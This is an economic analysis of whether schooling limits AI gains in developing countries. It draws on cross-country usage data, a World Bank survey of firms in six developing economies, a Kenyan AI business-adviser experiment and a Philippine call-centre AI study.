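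A correlation of 0.87 means that income accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the human-capital score (0.87² ≈ 0.76). Researchers can use only the remaining quarter to estimate the effect of human capital among countries of similar income. This roughly doubles the margin of error around the estimate, since 1/√(1 − 0.76) is about 2. Restoring the original precision would require about four times as many countries. Fan and Nguyen had complete scores for 85, so they would need about 340, which is more than exist.

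This research does not include an education variable, so it is not evidence for or against an effect of education on AI use. Citing the cross-country pattern as proof that schools determine AI use credits schools with the effects of whatever else higher incomes buy. It is equally wrong to conclude that income matters more than education, because the research did not test them against each other.

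In Fan and Nguyen's results, the regulation score is the strongest predictor of how much value a country gets from AI relative to its GDP, and income no longer matters once that score is in the regression. They recommend better policy frameworks on this basis. But the regulation score has a correlation of 0.90 with the human-capital score. Countries with capable regulators also tend to have educated workers and reliable internet access, so the effect attributed to regulation could come from any of these. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that this sort of overlap may also explain why income stopped mattering.

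The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a blog post on regional data, lists six constraints on AI adoption: electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions. Poor countries tend to be short of all six, and some of the shortages cause others. For example, people without a device or connection to practise on will find it hard to learn digital skills.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have the same problem. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF paper by Cerutti and colleagues, projects that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Its model assumes that a country's gain depends on its exposure to AI, its preparedness and its access to the technology. Human capital is one component of preparedness, so the model assumes from the start that poorly schooled countries gain less. The projection is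 a reasonable account of what would happen if skills matter in the way the model assumes, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Countries where schooling is unusually high or low for their income would provide better evidence. Vietnam has high test scores despite a low income, and several Gulf states have the reverse. There are too few such countries for a regression, but researchers can study them individually.

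### What people use it for

Two countries with the same adoption rate can use AI very differently. Anthropic's September 2025 report distinguishes automation, where a person hands over a task and takes the result, from augmentation, where the person works on it with the model. People leaned towards automation in countries with low use per head and towards augmentation in countries with high use, even after Anthropic allowed for differences in the tasks.

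The schooling argument could explain this pattern, since working through a problem with a chatbot takes enough knowledge to question its answers, but other explanations fit about as well. People who pay for data by the megabyte, or who write to Claude in their third language, have reason to keep conversations short. Handing over a task also doesn't necessarily indicate less skill. Experienced programmers do it routinely, and programmers make up a large share of Claude's users in places such as India, where Fan and Nguyen found use clustered in software, science and engineering.

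Anthropic reported in January 2026 that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, and personal matters a larger share in richer ones. So a good deal of AI use in developing economies is by people who are still in education. That makes it harder to treat schooling as a fixed condition that comes before AI. It also means that adoption figures overstate how much AI contributes to production there today, even if it helps the students later.

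The same report comes closest to showing, across countries, that educated users get more from the same tool. Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each prompt and each reply. The country averages for prompts and replies had a correlation above 0.9, so people in countries with more sophisticated prompts tend to get more sophisticated replies. Some of this is unavoidable, because a question about tax law requires an answer at a similar level. Nobody checked whether the more sophisticated replies were also more useful to the people who received them.

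Advanced AI use is relatively high in some poorer countries. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that Vietnam and Pakistan were among the leading countries for use of its more advanced tools, such as data analysis and coding agents. According to Newsbytes.PH's *Microsoft study* (2026), a quarter of Filipino workers in Microsoft's annual workplace survey counted as advanced users, compared with 16% worldwide. Vietnam's schools produce far better results than those in Pakistan or the Philippines, so advanced use does not seem to have a simple relationship with average learning.

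But these figures describe people who already use AI, or who already have the kind of job that a software company surveys. Where few people use AI, those who do are likely to be unusually able and motivated, and many are likely to be freelancers or software developers. As use spreads to shopkeepers and clerks, the average depth of use could fall even while the country gains. High averages among a small group of users are consistent with the view that a poor country can do a lot with a small number of skilled people, but they are not evidence about the much larger number who have yet to try the tools.

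## Small firms in Kenya and five other countries: who adopts AI and who gains

National usage figures don't show whether people use AI for work, or whether it improves their work. Surveys can show which firms use it, but measuring the gain takes an experiment that gives AI to some firms and not to others. A 2026 World Bank survey of firms in six developing economies, with the United States for comparison, found that well-managed firms were much more likely to use AI. In an earlier experiment in Kenya, researchers gave business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, and the weaker businesses ended up worse off. Both results show that the abilities of the people running a firm matter, but it is much less clear that people get these abilities from school.

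### Who took part in the survey

The Enterprise Survey on AI Adoption covered 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, 358 in Jordan and 392 in the United States. Interviewers returned to firms that had taken part in the standard business survey. In India, they interviewed firms by phone in seven languages in March and April 2026 (World Bank, 2026). The final Indian sample was about an eighth the size of the original sample. Statisticians adjusted the weights so that it still represents the same population of firms, but that can't correct for managers being more willing to take part if they are already interested in AI.

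The survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees in manufacturing, construction and certain services. In India, this excluded farms, banks, schools, hospitals and all informal businesses. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The survey therefore probably leaves out most people with very little schooling.

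The table shows the share of firms that had recently used a chatbot, and the share that used AI to automate a process or used AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The figures for the developing countries are simple averages, so Jordan counts as much as India.

| Use of AI | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Chatbot, 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
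| Chatbot, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automation, all firms | 24% | 10% |
| Agents or automation, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automation, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American firms in AI use, but the gap is much wider among larger firms, and widest for agents and automation. The World Bank also scored how advanced firms' AI use was, based on whether they used agents and automation, took on demanding tasks such as coding, applied AI across several business functions, and customised their tools. On a scale where large American firms score 100, the six countries trailed the United States by 13 points among small firms and by 48 among larger ones.

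A simple shortage of schooling does not explain this pattern well. Larger firms can usually hire educated workers more easily, so a shortage should hurt small firms most. But the comparison is imperfect, because large American firms probably have more office work to automate. A small registered firm may also be more unusual in Nigeria, where most businesses are informal, than in the United States.

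AI use also varies widely among the six countries. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported using AI about as much as American firms did, while firms in India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand reported less. If Kenya and Nigeria both matched the American rate of 34% for chatbots, the other four countries would have to average about 13% for the overall figure to be 20%. Firms in Mexico and Thailand reported less use than those in Kenya and Nigeria even though adults there have, on average, spent longer in school. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21% had adopted some form of AI, mostly chatbots on phones. English might help adoption in Kenya and Nigeria, though it is an official language in India too.

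These results are consistent with the low national usage rates in much of Africa, since most workers there don't work in the kind of firm the survey covers. They suggest that a country's average schooling is a poor guide to whether its registered businesses will try AI.

Other surveys give quite different levels of AI use. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, puts business adoption at 38% in Mexico and 35% in India, although the World Bank's survey has both countries below the United States. The World Bank's *How AI travels*, a blog post about a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 companies with professional investors, puts adoption at roughly 40% in emerging markets. Investors choose promising companies, so that high rate is unsurprising. Comparisons are safer within one survey than between surveys.

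Shallow use is also common in rich countries. About 70% of euro-area firms reported using AI in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), a news report on a European Central Bank study. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of firms in a group of rich countries had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity over three years. A firm in Jordan that uses a chatbot only to draft emails is therefore using AI as most European firms do, and its workers' schooling is not necessarily the reason its use is shallow.

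### What predicts adoption

The World Bank examined nine characteristics that might predict AI adoption in the six developing countries, using a separate regression for each to compare firms within the same country and sector. Adoption tended to be higher among better-managed firms, exporters, more productive firms, and firms with a record of innovation or research spending. The largest difference was 35 percentage points. The same kinds of firm also tended to use AI in more advanced ways.

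Firms with above-median management practices were 17.2 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms below the median. These are formal practices such as setting targets, checking whether the firm meets them, acting when it doesn't, and rewarding good performance. With overall adoption at around 20%, this gap would mean that about 29% of the better-managed half used AI and about 11% of the rest.

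Labour productivity predicts AI adoption much more weakly than the World Bank's text implies. The text says that a 1% rise in productivity goes with a 1.2% rise in the likelihood of adoption, but the chart's coefficient of 1.2 is in percentage points and applies to the logarithm of productivity. If that is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a firm twice as productive as another is only about 0.8 percentage points more likely to use AI (1.2 × ln 2), and a firm ten times as productive is less than 3 points more likely to use it. The association is also only borderline statistically significant.

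Computer use probably also affects AI adoption, since Henseke's European study found that it predicted adoption better than anything else. About three in ten workers at the surveyed firms in the six countries use a computer every day. But most of the firms already use messaging apps, social media and standard office software, so they don't need much new equipment to try a chatbot.

These results are associations and don't show what would happen if a firm changed one of these characteristics. Better managers may look harder for useful tools. Larger firms may have both better management and more reason to automate. Exporting might push firms to modernise, or the best firms might both export and use AI. Each characteristic has its own regression, so the estimates overlap and can't be added up. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether adopting AI helped exporters to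 upgrade.

The nine characteristics don't include workers' education. Neither do the listed topics of the follow-up interviews in India, which were technology, AI, jobs, constraints, expectations and policies. Researchers can link the interview answers to the original business survey, so they could add whatever it recorded about workers. Until someone does, the results can't show whether schooling or management matters more.

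Evidence from rich countries suggests that management influences AI adoption separately from schooling. *More than plug and play* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, followed British firms over time and found that their management practices predicted AI adoption. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compared Europe and the United States, also linked AI use to management. But the British paper also cites earlier work in which AI adoption was concentrated in firms with highly educated workforces. Educated people may make better managers, and good managers may hire educated people, so part of the apparent effect of management could be an effect of schooling.

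Firms that had not adopted AI mainly cited a lack of knowledge and high costs. "Lack of knowledge" could mean that a manager has never heard of a useful application, which an hour's demonstration might fix, or that nobody at the firm has the skills to use one, which could take years to fix. Managers may also misjudge what is holding them back, and those who run their firms badly are unlikely to cite poor management.

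Even so, firms in the six countries expect AI to raise their output by an average of 11% over three years with the same workforce, compared with 7% among American firms.

### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

The experiment in Kenya measured actual results. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited business owners starting in May 2023 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Owners had to pass basic attention checks and complete three surveys before the experiment started, which left 640. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Many sold food or clothes, kept animals or grew crops, and some ran computer shops. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom to about $340 near the top.

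The researchers sorted owners by gender and past business performance, then randomly assigned owners within each category either to get access to an AI adviser (322 owners) or to join a control group (318). Because the two groups were alike at the start, a later difference between them is good evidence of the adviser's effect.

The adviser ran on GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, and was free to use. An owner typed a question and got three to five suggestions, each with an explanation, and could type a number for more detail on one. The researchers instructed the adviser to keep its advice practical for a Kenyan business with little money. Asked about raising funds, for example, it would suggest family, friends or an informal savings group rather than venture capital.

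The control group got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, so that both groups received some help. Both also got regular reminders to use it. Earlier research had found that such guides have almost no effect because people rarely read them, and only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business.

Otis and colleagues then surveyed the owners four more times, from September to early November 2023. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index of business performance. Almost all owners (97%) completed all four surveys. However, owners reported their own earnings, and two months is a short time for a new product or a marketing campaign to pay off.

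On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to business performance. In the 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely performance varies between businesses), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Profits after the start of the experiment averaged 25,987 shillings a month among owners with the adviser and 25,699 among those without it.

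In the published version, Otis and colleagues report that the adviser made businesses with below-median past performance do nearly 10% worse, while those above the median may have done more than 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09), after adjusting for the number of effects tested. A well-known call-centre study found the opposite pattern, called skill-levelling, in which the least skilled workers gained most from AI.

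### Why the same tool could help one owner and hurt another

Weaker owners used the adviser about as much as stronger owners did, so the difference was not due to weaker owners ignoring it. According to Otis and colleagues, 90% of weaker owners asked it something, compared with 86% of stronger owners. Among those who did, the median number of messages was 9 in the weaker group and 8 in the stronger one, and the median owner in each group received 15 pieces of advice. The questions and answers also covered similar topics.

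Otis and colleagues conclude that owners differed in which advice they followed. For example, if some of the 15 suggestions would each raise a shop's profit by 5% and the others would each lower it by 5%, an owner who follows three good suggestions and one bad one would gain about 10%. Another owner with the same list who follows one good suggestion and three bad ones would lose about 10%. Choosing well matters less in narrow tasks such as drafting a reply to a customer, where most of the AI's suggestions are likely to be usable.

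The owners' accounts give some support to this explanation. Stronger owners who had the adviser described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or stocking a new car-wash detergent. Weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice to cut prices or advertise. Among weaker owners, about 53% of those with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described what they had changed, compared with 41% in the control group.

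But discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. In the control group, 55% of the stronger owners mentioned them, so the adviser only brought weaker owners up to roughly the same level. Profit margins may explain why the same step worked out differently. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount cuts its profit from 20 shillings to 10, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. If a shop buys the item for 50 shillings, the discount cuts its profit from 50 to 40, and it needs to sell only 25% more. If weaker businesses tend to have thinner margins, they could lose money on advice that is harmless for stronger ones.

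The explanation is less certain than the results. Otis and colleagues describe their analysis of the messages as exploratory, and a February 2024 version of the paper gave a different cause, that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The researchers' preplanned tests for changes in areas such as management, innovation and the use of technology also showed no clear effect once they allowed for the number of tests.

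### Schooling or business judgement

The experiment supports the idea that people need some skill to benefit from AI, but most of the evidence suggests that this skill is knowledge of one's own business rather than something learned at school. In the discount example, an owner needs school arithmetic to work out that sales must double, but has to know the customers and nearby competitors to judge whether they will.

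A lack of basic schooling probably doesn't explain the losses. Among the 640 owners, 53% had completed college, another 37% had started it, and only 10%, about 64 people, had never attended. Even if all of those 64 ran weaker businesses, at least four in five of the weaker owners had been to college. Unfamiliarity with chatbots doesn't seem to explain the losses either, since the adviser's effect did not differ detectably between owners who already used ChatGPT every week and those who did not.

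Higher education could still affect how much owners gain from the adviser. Almost half the owners had not finished college, so they could make up most of the weaker group. The reported tests compared the adviser's effect across past performance, gender and ChatGPT use, but not education. Having attended college also doesn't show how much someone learned there. Comparing owners with similar businesses but different test scores would be more informative, but the data from this experiment do not include test scores.

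Past performance is also an imperfect measure of business judgement. About three-fifths of the owners had been in business for a year or less, so a good location or a lucky start could have put someone in the stronger group. Owners with more money could also afford to try more of the adviser's ideas. The study randomised access to the adviser but not the initial strength of the businesses.

The experiment also can't show what happens to people with little or no schooling, because everyone in it could read an advertisement, complete surveys and type questions. Worryingly for a country's economic prospects, the results imply that AI could widen the gap between its businesses without raising their average performance. The World Bank cites research on Chinese firms that points in a similar direction, with larger productivity gains from AI at firms that were already big or productive.

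### Whether training can supply the missing skill

If the missing skill is business judgement, a country might be able to train current business owners instead of waiting for a new generation of pupils. Studies of ordinary business training, which Otis and colleagues review, find modest but worthwhile gains in productivity. But brief guidance does not seem to be enough. Before the Kenyan owners used the AI adviser, the researchers told them that it might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. They also taught owners to ask follow-up questions and describe their situation in detail. A sugarcane farmer, for instance, should mention the drought and the size of the plot. Weaker owners still lost money. They might have lost more without the guidance, but the experiment had no group that used the adviser without it.

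More substantial training has had better results in Czechia, though in very different conditions. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) describes AI Klub, a series of workshops for small and medium-sized firms held between October 2024 and February 2025. Experts explained how to use AI for tasks such as marketing, product development and finance, and owners then practised with ChatGPT and the design program Canva. The researchers randomly invited 112 firms and kept another 56 as a control group. According to the World Bank, the programme raised AI adoption by 26%, created new business connections and increased firms' growth.

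It isn't clear which part of the programme worked. Firms learned about AI but also met one another, and a new customer or supplier can help a firm grow without any software. The firms had all volunteered, and Czechia is a rich country where nearly everyone finishes secondary school. The researchers registered the trial in April 2025, two months after the workshops ended, and described its main outcomes only in broad terms. Registering that late gives less protection against selective reporting.

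*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), which shares an author with the Kenyan study, tested a more specific kind of help in an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups in an accelerator, a programme that supports young companies. One group attended workshops on how firms had reorganised their work around AI, while a control group attended workshops on general business topics. Start-ups in the first group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group.

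These start-ups had trouble finding where AI could help, which is a different problem from spotting bad advice. Examples from other firms seem to be a cheap way to solve it, and they address the lack of knowledge that firms reported to the World Bank. But revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of start-ups, so the examples did not help the weakest catch up. A few firms can produce an average increase of this size. If 95 of 100 start-ups stayed at $10,000 in revenue and the other five rose to $190,000, average revenue would also be 1.9 times as high.

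None of the three experiments tested whether training can stop weaker owners from losing money with AI. A follow-up in Kenya could give some owners the adviser alone, some the adviser with lessons on costs and pricing, and some only the lessons. Changing the tool might also work. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and an adviser that calculated a shop's margin before suggesting a discount would leave less to the owner's judgement. If either approach worked, the skill needed to gain from AI would be much less of a fixed limit than proponents of the schooling argument assume.

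The accelerator study also comes closest to showing firms moving into work that earns more per worker. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that the start-ups' revenue nearly doubled while their demand for labour did not change. Revenue differs from value added because part of it goes to suppliers, and start-ups in an accelerator are more ambitious than most firms. Still, the start-ups came from middle-income as well as high-income countries, and they received information about other firms, which costs far less than years of schooling.

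## The Philippines: call centres in a country with low test scores

Unlike the Kenyan experiment, the well-known call-centre study found that the weakest workers gained most from AI. About four in five of its agents worked in the Philippines, which has low PISA scores and an outsourcing industry that employs about 1.9 million people. This makes the Philippines one of the best places to test the claim that school results limit what a country can gain from AI.

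### Low averages and 1.9 million jobs

Filipino students improved in all three PISA subjects between 2022 and 2025 (Gregorio, 2026, *PH improves rank in int'l education assessment*), but they still scored around 100 points below the OECD average. The last column of the table gives the share who reached Level 2, the OECD's baseline, using figures from the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

| Subject | Philippines, 2025 | Change since 2022 | OECD average, 2025 | Filipino students at Level 2 or above, 2022 and 2025 |
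|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 373 | +17 | 482 | 23%, 32% |
| Mathematics | 371 | +16 | 463 | 16%, 21% |
| Reading | 367 | +20 | 461 | 24%, 31% |

In science, the Philippines finished ahead of only 14 other school systems. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results* (2023), almost no Filipino students were top performers in science in 2022, compared with 7% across OECD countries. The OECD found that Filipino students scored more than 30 points higher on the 2025 test of computational problem solving than their science results would predict.

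Filipinos older than about 23 never took PISA, because the Philippines first took part in 2018. But the country's 2025 scores are its highest so far, so older workers are unlikely to have had much better schooling on average.

The outsourcing industry, known locally as IT-BPM (information technology and business process management) or BPO (business process outsourcing), earned about $40 billion in 2025. That figure comes from *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article by the Philippine economist J.C. Punongbayan. Contact centres and related business services employed 1.68 million people, almost nine in ten of the industry's workers.

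An industry this large can exist alongside low average scores partly because employers hire only some of the population. The country has roughly two million 15-year-olds, and 31% of those in school reach Level 2 in reading. Even if 300,000 have left school, that is more than 500,000 people a year. Contact centres added about 60,000 jobs in 2025. Employers can therefore be selective, although the spare supply is smaller than the gap between those two figures, because they also have to replace the many agents who leave and a good agent probably needs to read better than Level 2 requires.

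English is another advantage. It is an official language, and American English dominates the media, partly because the Philippines was once an American colony. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, note that many Filipinos, especially those with a college education, speak it almost like native speakers because they start early at school. This advantage comes partly from education, so the industry's success doesn't show that schooling is unimportant.

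Wages matter too. The industry's revenue is about $21,000 a year per worker, which has to cover offices, equipment and profit as well as pay. An American agent on $15 an hour would cost about $31,000 in wages alone. Outsourcing firms can still offer enough to attract graduates because the country produces only about $4,000 a year per person. Weak schooling may even contribute to this advantage, since it probably helps keep pay low in the rest of the economy.

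### A chat assistant for support agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied agents who provided technical support by text chat for a large American software company. The agents helped small-business owners in the United States with problems such as a payroll error or a lost password, and a typical session lasted about 40 minutes. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, 89% of whom worked outside the United States.

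The AI assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, along with links to the company's technical documents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. On average, they followed 38% of the suggestions.

The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. Agents first had to complete a three-hour training session, which only two people ran, so members of the same team got access in different months. The average share of a team with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

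This staggered rollout let the researchers separate the assistant's effect from other changes at the company. For example, if agents who have just gained access go from 2.0 to 2.4 solved problems an hour, while colleagues still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. After adjusting for differences between agents and for their growing experience, the researchers estimated an increase of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97.

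Managers decided who got access first, and they might have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when each agent's team first got access, rather than the agent's own date, and found a larger gain. The company had also run a pilot in which it gave access to about half of some 50 agents, chosen at random. The researchers could identify 22 of the agents given access, and these improved by a similar amount. They did not know who was in the control group, however, so they compared the 22 with other colleagues.

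The gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and agents handled about 15% more chats an hour, partly by dealing with several at once. The share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The gains varied widely between agents. The researchers ranked agents by their past speed, success rate and customer satisfaction. The weakest fifth solved 36% more problems an hour with the assistant, while the strongest fifth solved no more than before. Agents in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour with it, while those with more than a year's experience did not improve. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

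For the best agents, success rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or that the agents accepted adequate replies instead of writing better ones. Like their colleagues, the best agents followed more of the suggestions over time, although they had less to gain.

The assistant also made agents' messages more fluent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate the messages from 1 to 5 for clarity and for how closely they resembled an American's writing. Scores were already high, with the middle half between about 4.3 and 4.7 on both measures. They rose after agents got the assistant, more so in the Philippines than in the United States. However, agents could copy suggestions word for word, so their own English may not have improved.

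### How experts' habits reach novices

The assistant could help novices because it had learned from experts. Its developers further trained a GPT-family language model on the company's past chats, using data on how each chat turned out, how long it took, and whether the agent was a top performer. One habit of good agents is to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but avoids fixing the wrong fault. Good agents may not be able to write down all their habits as rules, but a model can learn them from many examples. A new agent then sees a suggested question at the point where an expert would ask it.

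The agents' messages changed as this explanation predicts. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between strong and weak agents' messages was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. An agent's own messages from different months had a similarity of 0.67, so the assistant closed about half the gap to that level. Some of this may reflect copied text or a change in the problems customers brought.

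Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When the software crashed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. Crashes were rare, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The assistant supplied know-how that agents normally acquire through months of work, and the agents who lacked it gained most. Better-educated or more capable workers therefore don't always get more out of the same tool. The result is strong evidence against the idea that a worker's existing skill sets a ceiling on the gain from AI.

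Other studies have also found that AI narrows skill gaps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues review experiments on professional writing, law exams and management consulting in which weaker participants gained most from AI. In another study they review, an AI tool that suggested routes to taxi drivers cut the time they spent looking for passengers by 5%, and the least skilled drivers benefited most. But the consultants did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities, so whether AI narrows the gap depends on how good it is at the task.

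The call-centre result is limited evidence about schooling. The "weak" agents were weak only compared with their colleagues. Every agent had passed a hiring process, could write in English and could follow technical instructions, and the published results do not compare agents by education. The study therefore can't show how AI would affect the 69% of Filipino students who fall below Level 2 in reading, few of whom are likely to get such a job. AI could greatly narrow the skill gap among a country's call-centre agents while most of its people gain nothing.

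The design of the tool probably also explains much of the difference from Kenya. Kenyan owners had to judge general business advice for themselves, whereas the call-centre assistant handled a narrow set of problems, was trained on records of what had solved them, and made no suggestion when it had too little relevant data.

### Who keeps the gain

More productive call-centre agents do not necessarily make the Philippines richer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, hiring or contracts, and they say their study cannot show the effect on total employment or pay.

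A hypothetical call centre has 100 agents who each solve two problems an hour, and an American client pays it $5 per problem. AI then raises each agent's output by 15%, to 2.3 problems an hour.

| Outcome | Problems solved per hour | Price per problem | Agents | Revenue per hour | Revenue per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | $5.00 | 100 | $1,000 | $10.00 |
| Price falls, same amount of work | 200 | $4.35 | 87 | $870 | $10.00 |
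| Price falls, client sends more work | 230 | $4.35 | 100 | $1,000 | $10.00 |
| Price holds, same amount of work | 200 | $5.00 | 87 | $1,000 | $11.50 |
| Price holds, centre wins more work | 230 | $5.00 | 100 | $1,150 | $11.50 |

Revenue per agent rises only if the price per call falls by a smaller percentage than the time per call. If both fall by the same percentage, the American client gets the whole benefit, even if the centre keeps all its staff. It is hard to keep prices up when rival centres in India or South Africa can buy the same software. AI adds to this pressure by narrowing the gap between novices and experienced agents, who are one of the Philippines' advantages. If a novice with AI can match them, clients could hire novices in a cheaper country.

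Cheaper service might also increase outsourcing. An American firm that has never offered live support because of the cost might start offering it from Manila. In the table, a price cut of 13% has to bring in 15% more work to save every job. Customers contact support when something breaks, and a lower price doesn't change how often that happens, so much of the extra work would have to come from new clients or new services.

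The assistant was trained on chats written by top agents, so a company that owns it can also use their know-how in other countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for such data. They also point out that firms could respond to AI either by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace them. Replacing novices was difficult in 2020, but AI agents can now handle many support conversations from start to finish.

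### Jobs, revenue and the mix of work so far

*AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that employment in Philippine contact centres rose 4%, to 1.68 million full-time workers. Punongbayan puts growth across the whole outsourcing industry at 3.7% in 2025. But he adds that total employment can't isolate the effect of AI, because firms may cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired more people without it.

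The industry's targets partly show whether it expects to move into better-paid work. *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) describes a slow and a fast scenario from the industry's main association, IBPAP. *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (Ayeng, 2026) gives the 2026 target, which the association was then revising. The last column is revenue divided by the number of workers.

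| Year and scenario | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2026, target | $42.0 billion | 1.97 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, slow growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| 2028, fast growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |

The target for 2026 implies no increase in revenue per worker. By 2028, the fast scenario has 290,000 more workers than the slow one, but revenue per worker is less than 1% higher. Even the fast scenario therefore relies mostly on doing more work rather than more valuable work. If the projections include inflation, and prices rise by 2.5% a year, the 11% increase in revenue per worker between 2025 and 2028 is only about 3% after inflation. Value added per worker, which defines upgrading, could grow even less if firms spend more of their revenue on AI software.

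The projections are also weak evidence that AI is destroying jobs. IBPAP's original target for 2028 was 2.5 million workers, and the fast scenario is now 360,000 below that. But Punongbayan calculates that reaching the old target from the 2025 level would have required growth of 9.6% a year, while the new one requires about 4%, close to the recent rate. He concludes that the cut is partly a correction of overambitious plans. American politicians and regulators have also proposed measures to keep call-centre jobs in the United States, which could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines regardless of AI.

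Evidence from other developing countries is mixed. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. It also finds that generative AI is changing jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with global connections. Philippine contact centres are more like those firms than like the average employer in a poor country, so the favourable averages for developing countries may not apply to them.

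Call-centre employment is also a poor guide to how freelancers are faring. Filipinos who write, design or do office tasks for foreign clients through online platforms usually have no long-term contract, so a client who switches to AI can just stop posting jobs. FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies*, an essay from a Saudi non-profit, argues that AI is eroding the advantage of cheap labour, including in back offices, yet lists skilled online work among poorer countries' future exports. Both could be true if clients stop buying simple tasks but keep buying difficult ones, which would help skilled freelancers and hurt beginners.

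The mix of work is harder to track than the number of jobs. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports the contact-centre association's view that AI is creating new services and job categories. New job titles do not necessarily bring better pay, and official statistics are of limited help in tracking these changes. An economist cited in *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) argues that the country needs more detailed data to determine how AI is changing its jobs.

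### Moving up, and whether skills are the obstacle

Punongbayan lists complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated processes as higher-value services the Philippines could sell. In health insurance, for example, an agent might now tell patients whether the insurer has paid a claim. Working out why the insurer rejected a claim and preparing an appeal would be more valuable. That work requires knowledge of medical billing, judgement about which rejections are worth contesting, and secure handling of patients' records.

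Schooling seems more likely to limit this step than the earlier ones. A chat assistant can show a novice what an expert would write, but someone supervising an automated process has to notice when the AI is wrong, as the Kenyan owners had to. The country has very few top science students, which is a bad sign for services that need many analysts or engineers. But preparing insurance appeals doesn't require top marks in science, and people can learn billing rules at work.

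Asian Journal's *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says* (2026) cites World Bank and government studies that found employers want more advanced digital skills, while AI lowers the value of some routine work. *IT-BPM industry sees revenue exceeding $50 billion by 2028* (Desiderio, 2026) reports that IBPAP also identifies the supply of talent as a problem to solve in reaching $50 billion in revenue.

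A talent shortage could mean that too few Filipinos have the skills, which would support the schooling argument, or that those who have them want more money than outsourcing firms offer. In Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026), economists and education experts note that skilled Filipinos still look for better opportunities abroad. A nurse who moves to London instead of checking insurance claims in Manila adds to the industry's shortage, but her departure is not evidence of bad schools. The problem is wages if firms can fill their specialist jobs by raising pay, and more likely skills if the jobs stay empty even at higher pay.

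Retraining is the industry's main response, but there is little sign yet that it has moved many workers into better-paid jobs. IBPAP's outgoing president has said that its strategy now prioritises AI skills and higher-value work over adding staff, but almost nine in ten workers are still in the contact-centre segment, and the 2026 target implies no growth in revenue per worker. Punongbayan asks what workers are supposed to "upskill into", and proposes judging training by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more. The headline targets cover only revenue and employment, so the industry could meet them even if no trainees moved into better jobs.

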